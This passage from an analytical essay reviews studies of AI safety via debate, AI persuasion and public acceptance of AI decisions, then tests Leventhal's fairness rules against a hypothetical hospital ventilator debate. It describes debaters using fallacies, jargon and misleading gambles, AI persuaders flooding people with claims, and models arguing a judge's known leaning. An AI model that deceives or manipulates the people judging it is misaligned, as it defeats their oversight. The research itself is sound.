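| Mainstream beliefs | 64.2 → 71.1 | 63.4 → 55.9 |
| Skeptical beliefs | 62.0 → 69.0 | 59.3 → 64.3 |
| All | 63.2 → 70.1 | 61.4 → 60.0 |

For mainstream judges, much of debate's advantage over consultancy came from judges keeping right answers. They switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6 percent of debates and 22.9 percent of consultancies. Among skeptics, the difference between debate and consultancy was not statistically significant.

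The study is a weaker test of opposed beliefs than it looks. Before hearing any argument, the skeptics judged almost as many claims correctly as the mainstream group, so their general beliefs can't have had much effect on claims this narrow. Experts also set the answer key by checking the claims against journal articles, so a skeptic who distrusts those journals could dispute the scoring.

Carro and colleagues chose questions for which a false general belief would lead to a wrong specific answer. For example, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed will probably misjudge what American policy on them was. About half of the human judges started with the false belief about their topic. Each read one debate or took part in one consultancy. Debate raised the share of correct answers from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, while consultancy barely changed it (51.3 percent before and 48.8 percent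 after).

These judges started below the 50 percent expected from guessing, so a debate could have raised their score just by making them unsure. A score of 57.6 percent would fit 53 correct answers from 92 judges, and 92 people guessing at random would get at least 53 right about one time in eleven. A separate group that read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic got 58.4 percent right, which the researchers could not distinguish from guessing. The debate corrected some mistaken people, but it is less certain that it made them good judges.

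Voting seemed to help, as Irving and colleagues had hoped. When Carro and colleagues counted the votes of groups of judges, the groups' accuracy rose from 43.1 percent before the debate to 62.5 percent after it. Letting the judges discuss the debate did not improve accuracy further (63.0 percent before the discussion and 62.2 percent after).

Weaker AI models were less reliable judges of the same debates. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 79.0, a drop just short of statistical significance, and that of the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5. The larger models had less room to improve than the human judges because they already knew most of the answers. When the researchers instructed models to hold true or false beliefs, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved by about ten points and others hardly changed. Panels of three copies of one model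 got worse when they had to reach a consensus. Rahman and colleagues had found a more encouraging result. Their AI judges, given profiles imitating the human participants, got 78.5 percent right, while the participants got 70.1.

Irving and colleagues want a model to predict a human judge's verdicts, which is a different task from judging for itself, so the poor results do not directly refute their plan. But a developer could not assume that a debate that corrects people's mistakes would also correct the mistakes of the model standing in for them.

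### Tactics that sway a judge

A debater who wants to win may use whatever persuades the judge, true or not. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested four such tactics in debates over who committed the crime in a detective story. One side argued for the real culprit and the other for an innocent suspect. The researchers then rewrote one side's arguments to make them longer, fill them with jargon, include logical fallacies, or keep returning to the judge's first impression. They did this to the right side in some debates and to the wrong side in others. Each of 369 participants read one debate and earned a small bonus for naming the culprit.

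The tactics moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. The estimates for individual tactics ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant, so the experiment cannot show which tactic works.

Two features of the design probably made the tactics look stronger than they would be in practice. The researchers kept an altered debate only if it had moved at least one of six AI judges toward the manipulated side and none away from it. They also left the opponent's speeches unchanged when rewriting the other side, so the opponent never got to point out a fallacy or translate the jargon, which is how debate is supposed to protect the judge. The experiment shows that people are open to such tactics when nobody calls them out, but a test with an opponent who can respond would be needed to find out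 how much the missing rebuttals matter.

### Questions without an answer key

In 2025, many of the researchers who later ran the human study held debates on 145 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, such as whether very advanced AI threatens humanity (Carro, Mester and colleagues, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*). They asked four models each question several times in different words, and treated a consistent answer as the model's own view. The models then debated each other, with another AI model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the judge. Because the questions had no agreed answer, the researchers measured which side won, not whether the verdicts were correct.

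Debaters were more persuasive when they argued their own view, but a different AI model that compared individual arguments side by side rated the ones that went against a debater's view as clearer and more relevant. The second speaker had an advantage when the debaters took turns. When the researchers told models that the judge leaned the other way, the models often chose to argue the judge's side instead of their own.

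The first of these findings is a problem for fairness because a developer would often use two copies of one model as the debaters. If that model consistently favored giving a hospital's last intensive-care bed to the younger patient, the older patient's side would always get the less persuasive advocate. Swapping the copies' sides would not help, since they share the same view. A family could not notice this from reading a single debate.

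The AI judge chose the same position in about 85 percent of repeated debates on a question, regardless of which debater argued for it. Carro and colleagues suspect that the judge's prior views largely determined the verdicts. If so, whoever chooses the judge nearly chooses the outcome. But some of the dilemmas were fairly one-sided, and a good judge would also keep choosing a position with better arguments. The experiment used only one AI judge and no human judges, so its results can't separate the two explanations.

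Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, gave three models 1,000 everyday disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose the posts that had most divided the forum's users. Each model gave a verdict on who was to blame, read the others' reasons and could change its mind. No model was assigned a side to argue, so the exercise was closer to a jury's deliberation than to a trial.

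The format had a large effect. When GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash answered at the same time, GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict in 0.6 percent of the 1,000 cases and Gemini changed its own in 41.2 percent. When the models answered one after another, GPT-4.1 tended to agree with earlier speakers. The order of speaking could therefore change who was blamed for a quarrel. The models also had only the account of the person who wrote the post, so the other party to each quarrel got no hearing.

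Researchers can also judge a verdict without an answer key by how well a model defends it. Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, put critical questions to nine models about their verdicts on 200 ambiguous dilemmas, and AI judges scored the replies. The models generally defended their verdicts well. But for each model they could compare, the stated justification used a different type of argument from the earlier reasoning in at least a fifth of the dilemmas. An AI model classified the arguments, so some of the mismatches may be errors. Still, a hospital that passed on a model's stated reasons might not be telling the families why the model reached its verdict.

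### When the better persuader wins

A debate's verdict goes to whichever side persuades the judge, and AI systems have become very good at persuading people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured how far people agreed with a position on British policy before and after a text chat with an AI or a human persuader. On a 100-point scale, the AI systems shifted opinions 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters who had researched the issues in advance, and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers.

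The AI systems' advantage in persuasion seems to come from volume. They wrote 294 words per reply against the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited an AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had practiced against it. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also poor at spotting falsehoods. Their feeling that a persuader had lied barely correlated (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were false.

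All of these conversations were one-sided. In a debate the opponent has a reason to expose false claims, and two equally capable systems should be equally persuasive, so the study does not show that debate would mislead a judge. Debate between unequal sides is more worrying. A family with a human advocate would be at a disadvantage against an AI system unless the rules kept both sides' statements short, as Irving and colleagues proposed for other reasons. An opponent can also do less to counter a large number of arguments when the question is about values. If one side gives twelve reasons for putting the young first, perhaps none of them is false, but their number may still impress the judge.

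The AI systems' influence also faded. It had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 by the time the researchers contacted people again, five to ten months later. This hardly matters for a decision about a single hospital bed, because the decision is over. But a general rule stays in force, and the judges who adopted it might by then have returned to their old opinions. Judges who have heard both sides may hold on to their conclusions longer than people who heard only one, but the study did not test this.

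### Losers whom nobody asked

| Study | Who judged | What the debates were about | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, 2023 | People | Stories the judge had not read | Accuracy, confidence, length |
| Rahman and colleagues, 2025 | People with opposed beliefs; AI models | COVID-19 claims | Accuracy, confidence, changes of mind |
| Carro and colleagues, 2026 | People; AI models | Science and technology | Accuracy, confidence |
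| Liu and colleagues, 2026 | People | Detective stories | Choice of culprit, confidence, whether they noticed bias |
| Carro and colleagues, 2025 | One AI model | Moral dilemmas and opinions | Which side won, quality of arguments |
| Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025 | The debating models | Blame in everyday quarrels | Changes of verdict, agreement, values mentioned |

The verdicts in these experiments bound no one, so the researchers had no losing party whose acceptance they could measure. Some of the human debaters in the 2023 study did lose, and everyone filled in a feedback form afterwards. But the researchers had assigned one debater in each pair to defend the wrong answer, and someone in that position has no grievance when the judge rejects that answer.

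The people most like losing parties in these experiments are the judges in the COVID-19 study who still disagreed with the answer key after the debate, which happened in about 30 percent of cases. They recorded a final judgment, their confidence and their reasons, but nobody asked whether they would accept the debate as a fair way to settle, for example, a school's mask policy, even if it had not changed their minds.

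Hackenburg and colleagues asked people how well their conversation partner had understood them, which is closer to the measures used in research on hearings. On a 100-point scale, people felt 6.8 points more understood by the AI at full speed than by the AI held to human speed. MacCoun's warning about manipulation applies here too, because a system that writes a lot very quickly might make people feel heard without giving them any influence over the decision.

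Henselmans and colleagues reviewed the debate studies on moral questions and found that none had examined whether the verdicts could be justified. No published experiment on AI debate seems to have gone further and asked affected people whether they accept a verdict. Such an experiment would not be hard to run. Researchers could ask people whether a hospital should put younger patients first, show some of them a debate between two AI systems, others a single system's argument, and others no argument, and then announce a verdict chosen at random. They could then ask everyone whose side lost the Swedish questions about fairness and acceptance, without needing to know which verdict was right.

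## When do people accept decisions made by AI?

Outside AI debate, researchers have studied how people react to AI decisions, including those about hiring, bail and kindergarten places. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes and report that people generally support AI more readily when it assists human judgment than when it replaces it.

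The experiments mostly fit that pattern. People usually want a human to take part in the decision and some way to challenge it. They care much less about how closely the human looks at the case. Once they learn the result, whether they like it can matter far more than whether anyone has explained how the system works.

### Choosing a hiring system

Many employers already use software for the first round of hiring. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026) cites a survey that found 43 percent of American organizations used AI in personnel work in 2025, up from 26 percent in 2024. In an earlier survey of American, British and German executives, 88 percent agreed that such systems screen out qualified people whose resumes do not match the job description exactly.

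Wang and his or her colleagues' question was what makes such a system acceptable to applicants.

In a conjoint experiment, 1,919 American job seekers each saw eight pairs of hiring systems that differed in several features at once. They picked the system in each pair that they would rather face. About three quarters of them said that an AI system had evaluated them before.

The researchers set every feature of each system at random. The AI decided alone, screened applicants before a human chose among those who passed, or made suggestions to a human who decided. The system wrongly rejected 10, 20 or 30 percent of qualified applicants. It could also offer an explanation, a human evaluation from the start (an opt-out from the AI), a human review after a rejection (an appeal) or an independent audit for bias. Because the features varied independently, the researchers could measure how much each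 one changed the chance that people picked a system. For example, people picked 57.9 percent of the systems with an appeal and 42.3 percent of those without one, a difference of 15.6 percentage points.

| Change to the system | Increase in the chance that people picked it |
|---|---|
| A human decides after AI suggestions, instead of AI alone | 0.287 |
| A human decides after AI screening, instead of AI alone | 0.257 |
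| Wrongful rejections fall from 30 to 10 percent | 0.285 |
| Appeal | 0.156 |
| Opt-out | 0.129 |
| Explanation | 0.128 |
| Bias audit | 0.068 |

Together, the two kinds of human involvement raised the chance by 0.272, which is statistically indistinguishable from the effect of cutting wrongful rejections by two thirds. These are averages, so a minority with strong feelings could account for much of them. The audit came last, as Wang and colleagues had predicted, because it checks a system's results across groups and gives individual applicants nothing to use.

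### Appeals and errors

The experiment also tested why people want these features. People may value an appeal only because it can correct a mistake (the instrumental account), or also because it shows applicants that the employer takes them seriously (the relational account).

Suppose an appeal reverses half of all wrongful rejections. Among 100 qualified applicants, it would reverse five rejections if the system wrongly rejects 10 percent and fifteen if it wrongly rejects 30 percent. If people want an appeal only to correct mistakes, they should value it about three times as much in the worse system.

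The effect of an appeal changed by only 0.001 between the lowest and highest error rates. Because a small study can miss a real difference, the researchers had decided in advance to call a change negligible only if its whole 90 percent confidence interval lay between −0.05 and 0.05. The change for the appeal passed this test easily, with an interval from −0.020 to 0.022, and the change for the opt-out also passed. The change for human involvement failed, but its effect was smaller at the highest error rate than at the lowest, while the instrumental account predicts it would be larger. The effect was 0.285 at the lowest error rate, 0.289 at the middle one and 0.239 at the highest. The drop was not significant under a different statistical model, so it may not be real.

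The bias audit also passed the test, but this means less because its value could have risen by almost half without failing. It was worth only 0.066 at the lowest error rate, and its interval reached 0.032.

The result for appeals is strong evidence against the simplest instrumental account, but it does not establish the relational one. Wang and colleagues point out that participants knew only that an appeal was available, not how well it worked. They may have expected an employer with a careless system to run careless appeals, or taken the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system was better than its stated error rate. The format could also have produced the result, because people comparing two systems on six features, eight times in a row, may simply count the attractive features and so give an appeal the same weight whatever the error rate. Participants also didn't have to spend time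 or effort on the appeals, as they would on real ones.

The finding matters for contested value questions because nobody can state an error rate for them. If people wanted appeals only to correct mistakes, the two families competing for a hospital bed would have no agreed way to judge the value of an appeal. The job seekers' steady preference for appeals suggests that both families might still want one. This is an extrapolation, since everyone in the experiment could agree that rejecting a qualified applicant was a mistake.

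### A hearing before a machine

An earlier study, *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022), had Americans read stories about court decisions involving John Smith, a 25-year-old. In one story he fails to get a refund for a $2,500 camera with a smudge on the lens, in another he is denied bail, and in a third he gets the maximum sentence for manslaughter. The stories varied in whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John had a hearing, and whether anyone could follow how the decision was made, but John always lost. At a hearing before the algorithm, he spoke to a computer that transcribed his words and assessed his credibility and emotions. The stories described the human and the algorithm as equally expert.

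Participants thought the human proceedings were fairer, but a hearing raised the ratings of both kinds of judge, so people did not regard speaking to a machine as pointless. Chen and colleagues conclude that an AI judge that offers a hearing, or whose decision is easier to follow, can seem as fair as a human judge who offers neither. This "algorithmic offsetting" requires the AI court to offer something the human court lacks, so it is most relevant where the alternative is an official who decides from a file.

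A decision that was easy to follow used a flowchart, so John could work out how much each factor had counted and what would have changed the result. It did not have to come with reasons. A judge's written opinion, by contrast, defends the result. An AI system can write a fluent defense without letting anyone trace how it reached the decision.

In an exploratory analysis, people's preference for human judges had more to do with beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness than with whether John had a voice or the judge understood him. Chen and colleagues therefore suggest that the gap may shrink or disappear where people can see figures showing that the algorithm is more accurate. The hiring experiment casts some doubt on this, because its participants saw an error rate for every system and still preferred human involvement at each rate. They may not have believed the figures, or they may have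 wanted someone to consider their own circumstances, which an average error rate does not reflect. They were also choosing for themselves, while participants in the court experiments judged a stranger's case.

### A human who barely looks

An authority could also close the gap by putting a human in charge of the algorithm. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, with two experiments in which 7,651 participants evaluated sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. The fairness gap disappeared when a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation and had the final say, even if the human hardly checked the recommendation. *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, an experiment with 264 participants, also found that people rated decisions by a human and an AI together much like decisions by a human alone.

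The gap closed completely among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. Perhaps people who already distrust the courts are less reassured by a judge's signature.

Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which token oversight makes a flawed algorithm look legitimate. The hiring experiment offers some evidence of a similar effect. When an AI screens applicants first, no human sees the people it rejects, so for them the system is much like an AI that decides alone. Yet participants valued this arrangement almost as much as having a human make every decision. They may have imagined themselves among the applicants who pass.

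Real reviewers may also protect people less than their title suggests. Wang and colleagues cite research in which reviewers deferred to the recommendations they were supposed to check, and other research in which their interventions made the results less accurate. A nominal reviewer may be an even easier way to win acceptance than the courtesy that worried MacCoun. Being honest about the review would not necessarily solve the problem, because how closely the human checked made little difference to the fairness ratings. If a hospital truthfully told a family that a doctor had spent thirty seconds approving the algorithm's choice, the family might still be reassured.

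### Once the result is in

Esch, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *AI Resource Allocation*, studied how people react after an AI has made a decision. They asked 929 adults in Germany to imagine four allocations: tasks at work, working-time arrangements, garden plots and kindergarten places. Participants entered their preferences and later learned whether they had got what they wanted, which the researchers determined at random. Before learning the result, some participants received no explanation, some read a short list of the factors the AI had considered, and others read a technical account with a diagram of a neural network.

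Getting what they wanted raised people's acceptance by 0.69 points on a five-point scale and their rating of the procedure's fairness by 0.83 points, although the procedure was the same for winners and losers. The explanations had no overall effect on fairness, trust, acceptance or willingness to use the system, and they did not help losers more than winners. The analysis showed evidence against an effect, not just a lack of evidence for one. People also reacted better to the AI when they considered the task mechanical rather than human, though this mattered much less than the result.

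The job seekers, by contrast, clearly valued explanations. One likely reason is that they saw two systems side by side and could notice when one lacked an explanation. Each German participant saw only one version, so they could not compare it with another. People may want an explanation when they choose a system but not miss it when nobody offers one.

The German explanations also described how the AI allocated places in general, not why a particular participant had lost. Participants could not appeal or speak to a human, so the experiment does not show whether those options would soften a loss. They also knew the allocations would not really affect them, and a parent whose child is refused a real kindergarten place might care more about the reasons.

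*Ruled by robots* (2024) comes closer to a dispute about values because it concerns how to redistribute money. More than 60 percent of participants preferred an algorithm to a human as the decision-maker, yet they rated decisions made by humans more favorably. Their ratings depended mainly on their own material interests and ideas of fairness. People who choose an AI to settle a dispute may therefore still resent its decision.

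### Hearing from the other side

An AI system can also help people accept a decision that it does not make. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) built a system to strengthen losers' consent by letting people hear from others with different views. In the experiment, 181 Americans voted on three proposals: a minimum wage of $30 an hour, the use of race and gender in hiring, and priority for domestic job applicants. Whichever way they voted, they then saw a message that the majority had voted against them.

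About half of the participants had earlier talked to an AI interviewer for 45 minutes about their lives and opinions. Separately, before the result, the researchers showed about half of them a display that arranged other participants by how strongly an AI model predicted they would support the proposal. Those who saw the display had to open the profiles of three people with different views, and could listen to recordings of those people describing their experiences.

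Among people who had not done the interview, the display increased trust in the outcome by 0.71 standard deviations and understanding of the decision by 0.77. The effect on willingness to comply was smaller (0.34) and statistically borderline. Support for the policies did not measurably change. The display seems to have made losing more acceptable without persuading people they had been wrong, as losers' consent requires.

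The interview made people feel more heard, but it weakened the display's effect on trust by 0.53, leaving a gain of only about 0.18 for those who got both. Fulay and colleagues suspect that the interviewed participants felt more invested and took the loss harder. This resembles Folger's frustration effect. A hospital that let a family brief an AI debater at length and then ruled against them could face the same reaction.

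The comparison also makes the display look better than it is, because people without it saw little more than an announcement that they had lost. And the researchers made up the majorities, choosing which profiles to show so that the average support would match the announced result. One participant rightly wondered whether the percentages were real, but hearing their own recording convinced them that the profiles were genuine, which they were. A tool that lets losers hear from real people could therefore also make a false result more believable.

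### Applying anyway

Hiring shows that people may submit to real AI decisions that they hardly accept. Wang and colleagues asked job seekers whether employers have the right to make hiring decisions with AI, a direct measure of perceived legitimacy. The average answer was 2.85 on a five-point scale, while the average intention to apply to such employers was 3.24. About 8 percent doubted the employer's right but intended to apply anyway. People who need work may apply whatever they think of the procedure, so a large number of applications is not evidence that people accept an employer's system.

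The law gives applicants more control in some places than in others. New York City requires employers who use covered hiring tools to commission a bias audit and to tell applicants how to request an alternative process, but it does not require them to provide one. The European Union's data protection law gives people a qualified right not to be subject to certain fully automated decisions, along with rights to human intervention and to contest the result. The European rules are closer to what the job seekers wanted, since they valued the audit least. Audits still have value because they can reveal discrimination that no single applicant could detect.

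Arbitration can rest on firmer consent because the parties agree to it in a contract, but how firm that consent is depends on whether they could negotiate the terms. The camera buyer in the court experiments had to accept arbitration because the seller's purchase terms required it. If such terms also specified an AI arbitrator, his only consent to it would be buying the camera. Two companies that negotiated the same clause would have consented much more fully.

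How often people use a free right to a human decision would be better evidence of whether they accept AI decisions than the fact that they filled in an application form or bought something. An employer could offer every rejected applicant a human review, much as the American court programs let litigants reject an award, and count how many ask for one. A low number would suggest acceptance only if applicants knew about the review and thought the reviewer might change the result.

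## How well would an AI debate meet Leventhal's rules for fair procedures?

Nobody seems to have asked the losing side of an AI debate whether it was fair, but an authority can look for faults in a debate before anyone loses. *What Should Be Done with Equity Theory?* (Leventhal, 1980) proposed six rules that make a useful checklist. People may use them to judge whether a procedure for sharing out rewards and resources is fair. Sharing out resources is closer to a hospital's problem than the court disputes Thibaut and Walker had studied. The table follows the summary in *Procedural Justice: A Historical Review and Critical Analysis* (Bobocel and Gosse, 2015).

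| Rule | What a fair procedure does |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Works the same way for different people and at different times |
| Bias suppression | Keeps out self-interest and "blind allegiance to narrow preconceptions" |
| Accuracy | Draws on the best information and informed opinion available |
| Correctability | Lets people change or reverse wrong decisions |
| Representativeness | Takes in the concerns of every group and person it may affect |
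| Ethicality | Fits the moral values of the person judging it |

Leventhal reached these rules mostly by reasoning. Bobocel and Gosse call most of his ideas speculative, because researchers had done little systematic work on procedures for allocating rewards. He expected the rules' relative importance to depend on the situation.

Later studies support Leventhal's list of rules better than they support any ranking of them. When Greenberg asked managers in 1986 what had made their performance evaluations fair or unfair, they mentioned consistent standards and the ability to appeal, but also two-way communication, which Leventhal had not listed separately. Experimenters have mostly varied voice, which most researchers count under representativeness, so the other five rules have less experimental support.

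Tyler's *What Is Procedural Justice?* drew on interviews with 652 people in Chicago who had recently dealt with the police or the courts. Their belief that the procedure was fair was most closely tied to the judgment that officials had tried hard to be fair (standardized weight 0.30), followed by the officials' honesty (0.23) and ethical conduct (0.21). Representation (0.17), the quality of decisions (0.17) and the chance to correct errors (0.14) came next. Consistency had a weight of 0.04, statistically indistinguishable from zero, although four early studies had found that it mattered most.

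This is a poor reason to ignore consistency. People seldom see how officials treat others, and only a third of the Chicagoans knew of a relative, friend or neighbor with a recent experience to compare with their own. Consistency also mattered more to people who had received a bad outcome. Some of Tyler's measures were narrower than Leventhal's rules. For example, he measured ethicality by whether officials were polite and showed concern for people's rights.

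Leventhal's six rules describe what people tend to find fair. *How do We Know When We are Treated Fairly?* (2015), a review of such rules, distinguishes this descriptive use from a normative one. A debate that met all six would probably seem fair to many people, but that alone would not make its verdicts legitimate.

### A debate about ventilators

Suppose a hospital expects an epidemic to leave it short of ventilators, and wants to know whether younger patients should get them first. The intensive-care bed case raised the same disagreement about age, but here the hospital needs a general rule. It holds a debate in seven steps. The protocol is deliberately crude so that its faults are easy to see.

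| Step | What the hospital does | Rules most at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Frame the question | Officials ask, "Should younger patients get ventilators first?" | Representativeness, ethicality |
| Choose the positions | One side says yes and the other says no | Representativeness |
| Assign debaters | Two copies of one AI model get their sides by coin toss | Bias suppression |
| Argue and rebut | The "yes" side speaks first, and each side gets two rebuttals | Consistency, accuracy |
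| Judge | A senior doctor at the hospital picks the winner | Bias suppression, consistency |
| Publish reasons | The hospital posts a summary of the doctor's reasons | Ethicality |
| Appeal | Opponents may ask for a second debate | Correctability |

### Getting the same verdict twice

Testing for consistency does not require a right answer. Testers can run the debate many times and count how often each side wins. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the "yes" side wins 70 percent of the runs. If the runs are independent, the chance that two of them agree is the chance that "yes" wins both plus the chance that it loses both:

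0.7² + 0.3² = 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58

A lead of 70 to 30 makes the verdict only slightly more repeatable than a coin toss. If two hospitals each held this debate, they would adopt opposite rules 42 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if each tossed a coin. A patient's priority could then depend on which hospital the ambulance reached.

Some of the variation may come from the order of speaking, which testers can check by letting each side go first in half of the runs. Order mattered in the experiment on handwritten digits by Irving and colleagues. With six pixels revealed and an opponent that did not have to commit to a particular false answer, the honest debater won 81.5 percent of games when it moved second and 67.4 percent when it moved first. When the opponent had to name its digit at the start, the honest debater won 90.4 percent moving second and 87.4 percent moving first. Making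 debaters commit to their positions, as the hospital does, may therefore reduce the effect of order. But part of the reduction probably came from the honest debater winning about 90 percent of its games, which left less room for order to matter.

Irving and colleagues suggest three remedies. The debaters could make their statements at the same time. The judge could read two debates with the order reversed and decide who did better overall, which doubles the reading. Or the disadvantaged side could get a head start, as in the board game Go, where the second player usually gets 6.5 extra points. A head start works only if judges give scores instead of just naming a winner, and if testers have measured how large the advantage is.

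To reduce the remaining variation, the hospital could hold five debates and adopt the majority verdict. In the illustration, "yes" would then win 84 percent of the time, and two hospitals would agree 73 percent of the time. But repetition doesn't show that "yes" should win. If "yes" wins because its debater is more persuasive or the judge is biased, holding five debates will make that unfair result more likely.

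### One model on both sides

Irving and colleagues recommend using the same AI model for both debaters, because a much stronger debater could tell lies that its opponent cannot refute. This makes the two equally capable, but assigning sides by coin toss cannot make them equally persuasive if the model leans toward one side, as the debates on moral dilemmas suggest.

Testers could have the model argue each position in turn against a third model that stays the same. If "yes" wins far more often, either the case for "yes" is better or this model argues it better. Repeating the test with models from several developers would help separate these explanations. If the winning position changes with the model, the hospital is probably measuring how well each model argues each side.

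The hospital could then choose two models that lean in opposite directions and hold the debate twice, swapping their sides. That would mean giving up another of Irving and colleagues' ideas, which is to let each debater see the other's internal computations so that it can easily discover a deliberate lie. This is far easier to arrange with two copies of one model than with models from two competing companies. The hospital would also have to check that its two models were about equally strong.

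The judge in this protocol is a doctor who works for the hospital, so she has a stake in the verdict. If younger patients come off ventilators sooner, putting them first would free machines and improve the hospital's figures. An outsider would not have this interest, but every human judge has an age, and probably parents or children, so nobody can judge this question without some personal interest in it. An AI judge has no age, but its developer may want to keep the hospital as a customer.

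The practical remedy is to draw a panel from different age groups, to balance the interests that the hospital cannot remove. Testers could give the same transcripts to judges of different ages and employers and compare their verdicts. A difference would show that whoever picks the judge has some power over the rule, but it would not prove selfishness, since older judges may know more about what it is like to be old. Asking judges for their opinions before the debate would help testers look for preconceptions, which excluding interested parties cannot remove.

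### What reaches the judge

Leventhal's accuracy rule concerns the information behind a decision, so testers can apply it even when nobody can say whether the verdict is right. The ventilator question depends partly on facts, such as how much survival falls with age after accounting for other illnesses, and how long patients of different ages need a ventilator.

The debate that Irving and colleagues describe deliberately leaves out most of what a judge might want to know. Each debater answers the other's last statement, and they follow a single line of argument to a point that the judge can check. A debater needs to expose only one flaw in the opponent's case. This works well for a long proof, where one false step is enough to undermine the conclusion. But the case for putting younger patients first rests on several considerations, and refuting one does not refute the others. Younger patients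 have had fewer years of life, they stand to gain more, and they may be more likely to survive.

Irving and colleagues propose addressing a version of this problem by having one debater summarize all the evidence and the other attack any part of the summary. They expect this to work when the considerations combine in some simple way, such as addition, but are unsure about other cases. In the ventilator debate, people disagree mainly about how to combine the considerations.

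Before the debate, testers could ask experts with opposing views to list the facts and arguments that a judge should hear. Afterwards, they could count how many of the listed items reached the judge and how many false statements went unanswered. Irving and colleagues also suggest asking for the judge's opinion after every statement. If the final statement still changes the judge's opinion, the debate was too short.

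Requiring both debaters to use a file of agreed facts would keep the argument about values from depending on a mistaken survival figure. The judge should also be free to find that the evidence does not settle a point. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance, but only if the debater successfully argues that ignorance is justified. Otherwise, a debater could safely answer "nobody can know" to every question.

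### Positions nobody argues

The choice between "yes" and "no" leaves out many rules that people might prefer. The hospital could hold a lottery, treat patients in order of arrival, favor those most likely to survive, put nurses first because they can return to work, or use age only to break ties. Someone who wants a lottery will hear the "no" side argue against age, but perhaps for reasons she rejects, and nobody will mention the lottery. Many people may also answer "Should younger patients go first?" differently from "Should older patients wait?", even though both describe the same rule.

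To find out what is missing, testers could ask patients, families, nurses and disability groups which rule they favor and why, before the officials write the question. They would then count how many of these people could find their rule and their main reason for it in the transcript. A low count would mean the debate failed on representativeness, even if every judge agreed on the verdict.

In the original protocol each debater picks its own answer, so one could propose a lottery. Letting debaters choose would bring in some options, but a debater rewarded for winning will choose the answer most likely to win, and both may choose the same one. The concerns of a small group could still go unheard, though under Leventhal's rule they should be included even if they are bound to lose.

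Adding positions and debating them two at a time creates another difficulty. Suppose three judges rank three rules as follows.

| Judge | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Younger first | Best survival odds | Lottery |
| B | Best survival odds | Lottery | Younger first |
| C | Lottery | Younger first | Best survival odds |

If the debates do not change the rankings, "younger first" beats "best survival odds" by two votes to one, "best survival odds" beats the lottery, and the lottery beats "younger first". When the winner of the first debate then faces the remaining rule, the rule that enters last always wins, so whoever sets the schedule chooses the verdict. Having the judges read all the positions and then score each one on the same scale would be safer, though it would give them much more to read.

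### Correcting a verdict

The hospital's appeal is just another debate, so it can reverse a verdict without anyone having found a mistake. If "yes" wins 70 percent of runs, as in the earlier illustration, a second debate will reverse the first 42 percent of the time. Each losing side would have a good reason to keep appealing.

A useful appeals process reverses flawed verdicts more often than sound ones. Testers can check this by planting errors in some trial debates, such as a false survival figure or a missing submission from a patients' group, and comparing the reversal rates. If appeals overturn 40 percent of the verdicts with planted errors and 40 percent of the others, they aren't separating flawed verdicts from sound ones. Testers don't need to know the right rule for ventilators to do this, but the test covers only mistakes that both sides would recognize as mistakes.

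The appeal should go to different judges, who ask whether something specific went wrong, such as a factual error, a concern that the debaters ignored, or a judge's undisclosed conflict of interest. People also need to know that they can appeal. Only 33 percent of the Chicagoans in Tyler's study knew of an organization where they could have complained about unfair treatment. The chance to correct errors mattered more to those who had been to court (0.25) than to those who had dealt with the police (0.10), so it may matter most in formal procedures such as an AI debate.

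A patient who needs a ventilator tonight cannot wait for a hearing, but a doctor who was not involved in the decision could check within minutes whether the staff had applied the rule properly to that patient. Objections to the rule itself could go to a review on a fixed date, provided the reviewers can change the rule.

### Objections to the debate itself

The ethicality rule is the hardest to test because it depends on each person's own values. Some people may think it wrong to let machines argue over whose life to save, however good the arguments are. Others may think it wrong to debate ranking patients by age at all, just as they would refuse to debate ranking them by race. The hospital could survey the public about each step before the debate, while nobody knows who will win. If many people object to a step, the hospital can change it, but no change to the steps will satisfy someone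 who objects to holding the debate.

The debaters' conduct is easier to improve. When only winning counts, a debater that is behind has little to lose from a risky tactic, such as a subtle new argument or a misleading one. Irving and colleagues suggest that judges award a score, so that gambles that usually fail would lower the debater's score. They also suggest telling judges to punish a debater whom the opponent catches misleading them, even if the result does not answer the original question. That may be a good way to train honest systems, but it is a bad way to choose a hospital's rule. People who want younger patients to go first would lose because a debater they did not choose had cheated on their side. If the judge catches a debater cheating, the hospital should repeat the debate with a different one.

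No rule on Leventhal's list requires an authority to explain its decisions. In *Procedural justice in public health care resource allocation*, Dolan, Tsuchiya and colleagues use a similar list from legal studies, with transparency in place of ethicality. Published reasons can still violate the ethicality rule if they are not the real ones. To check for this, the hospital could have the judge write down her reasons before any official sees the verdict, and testers could compare her notes with the published summary.

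### When one rule works against another

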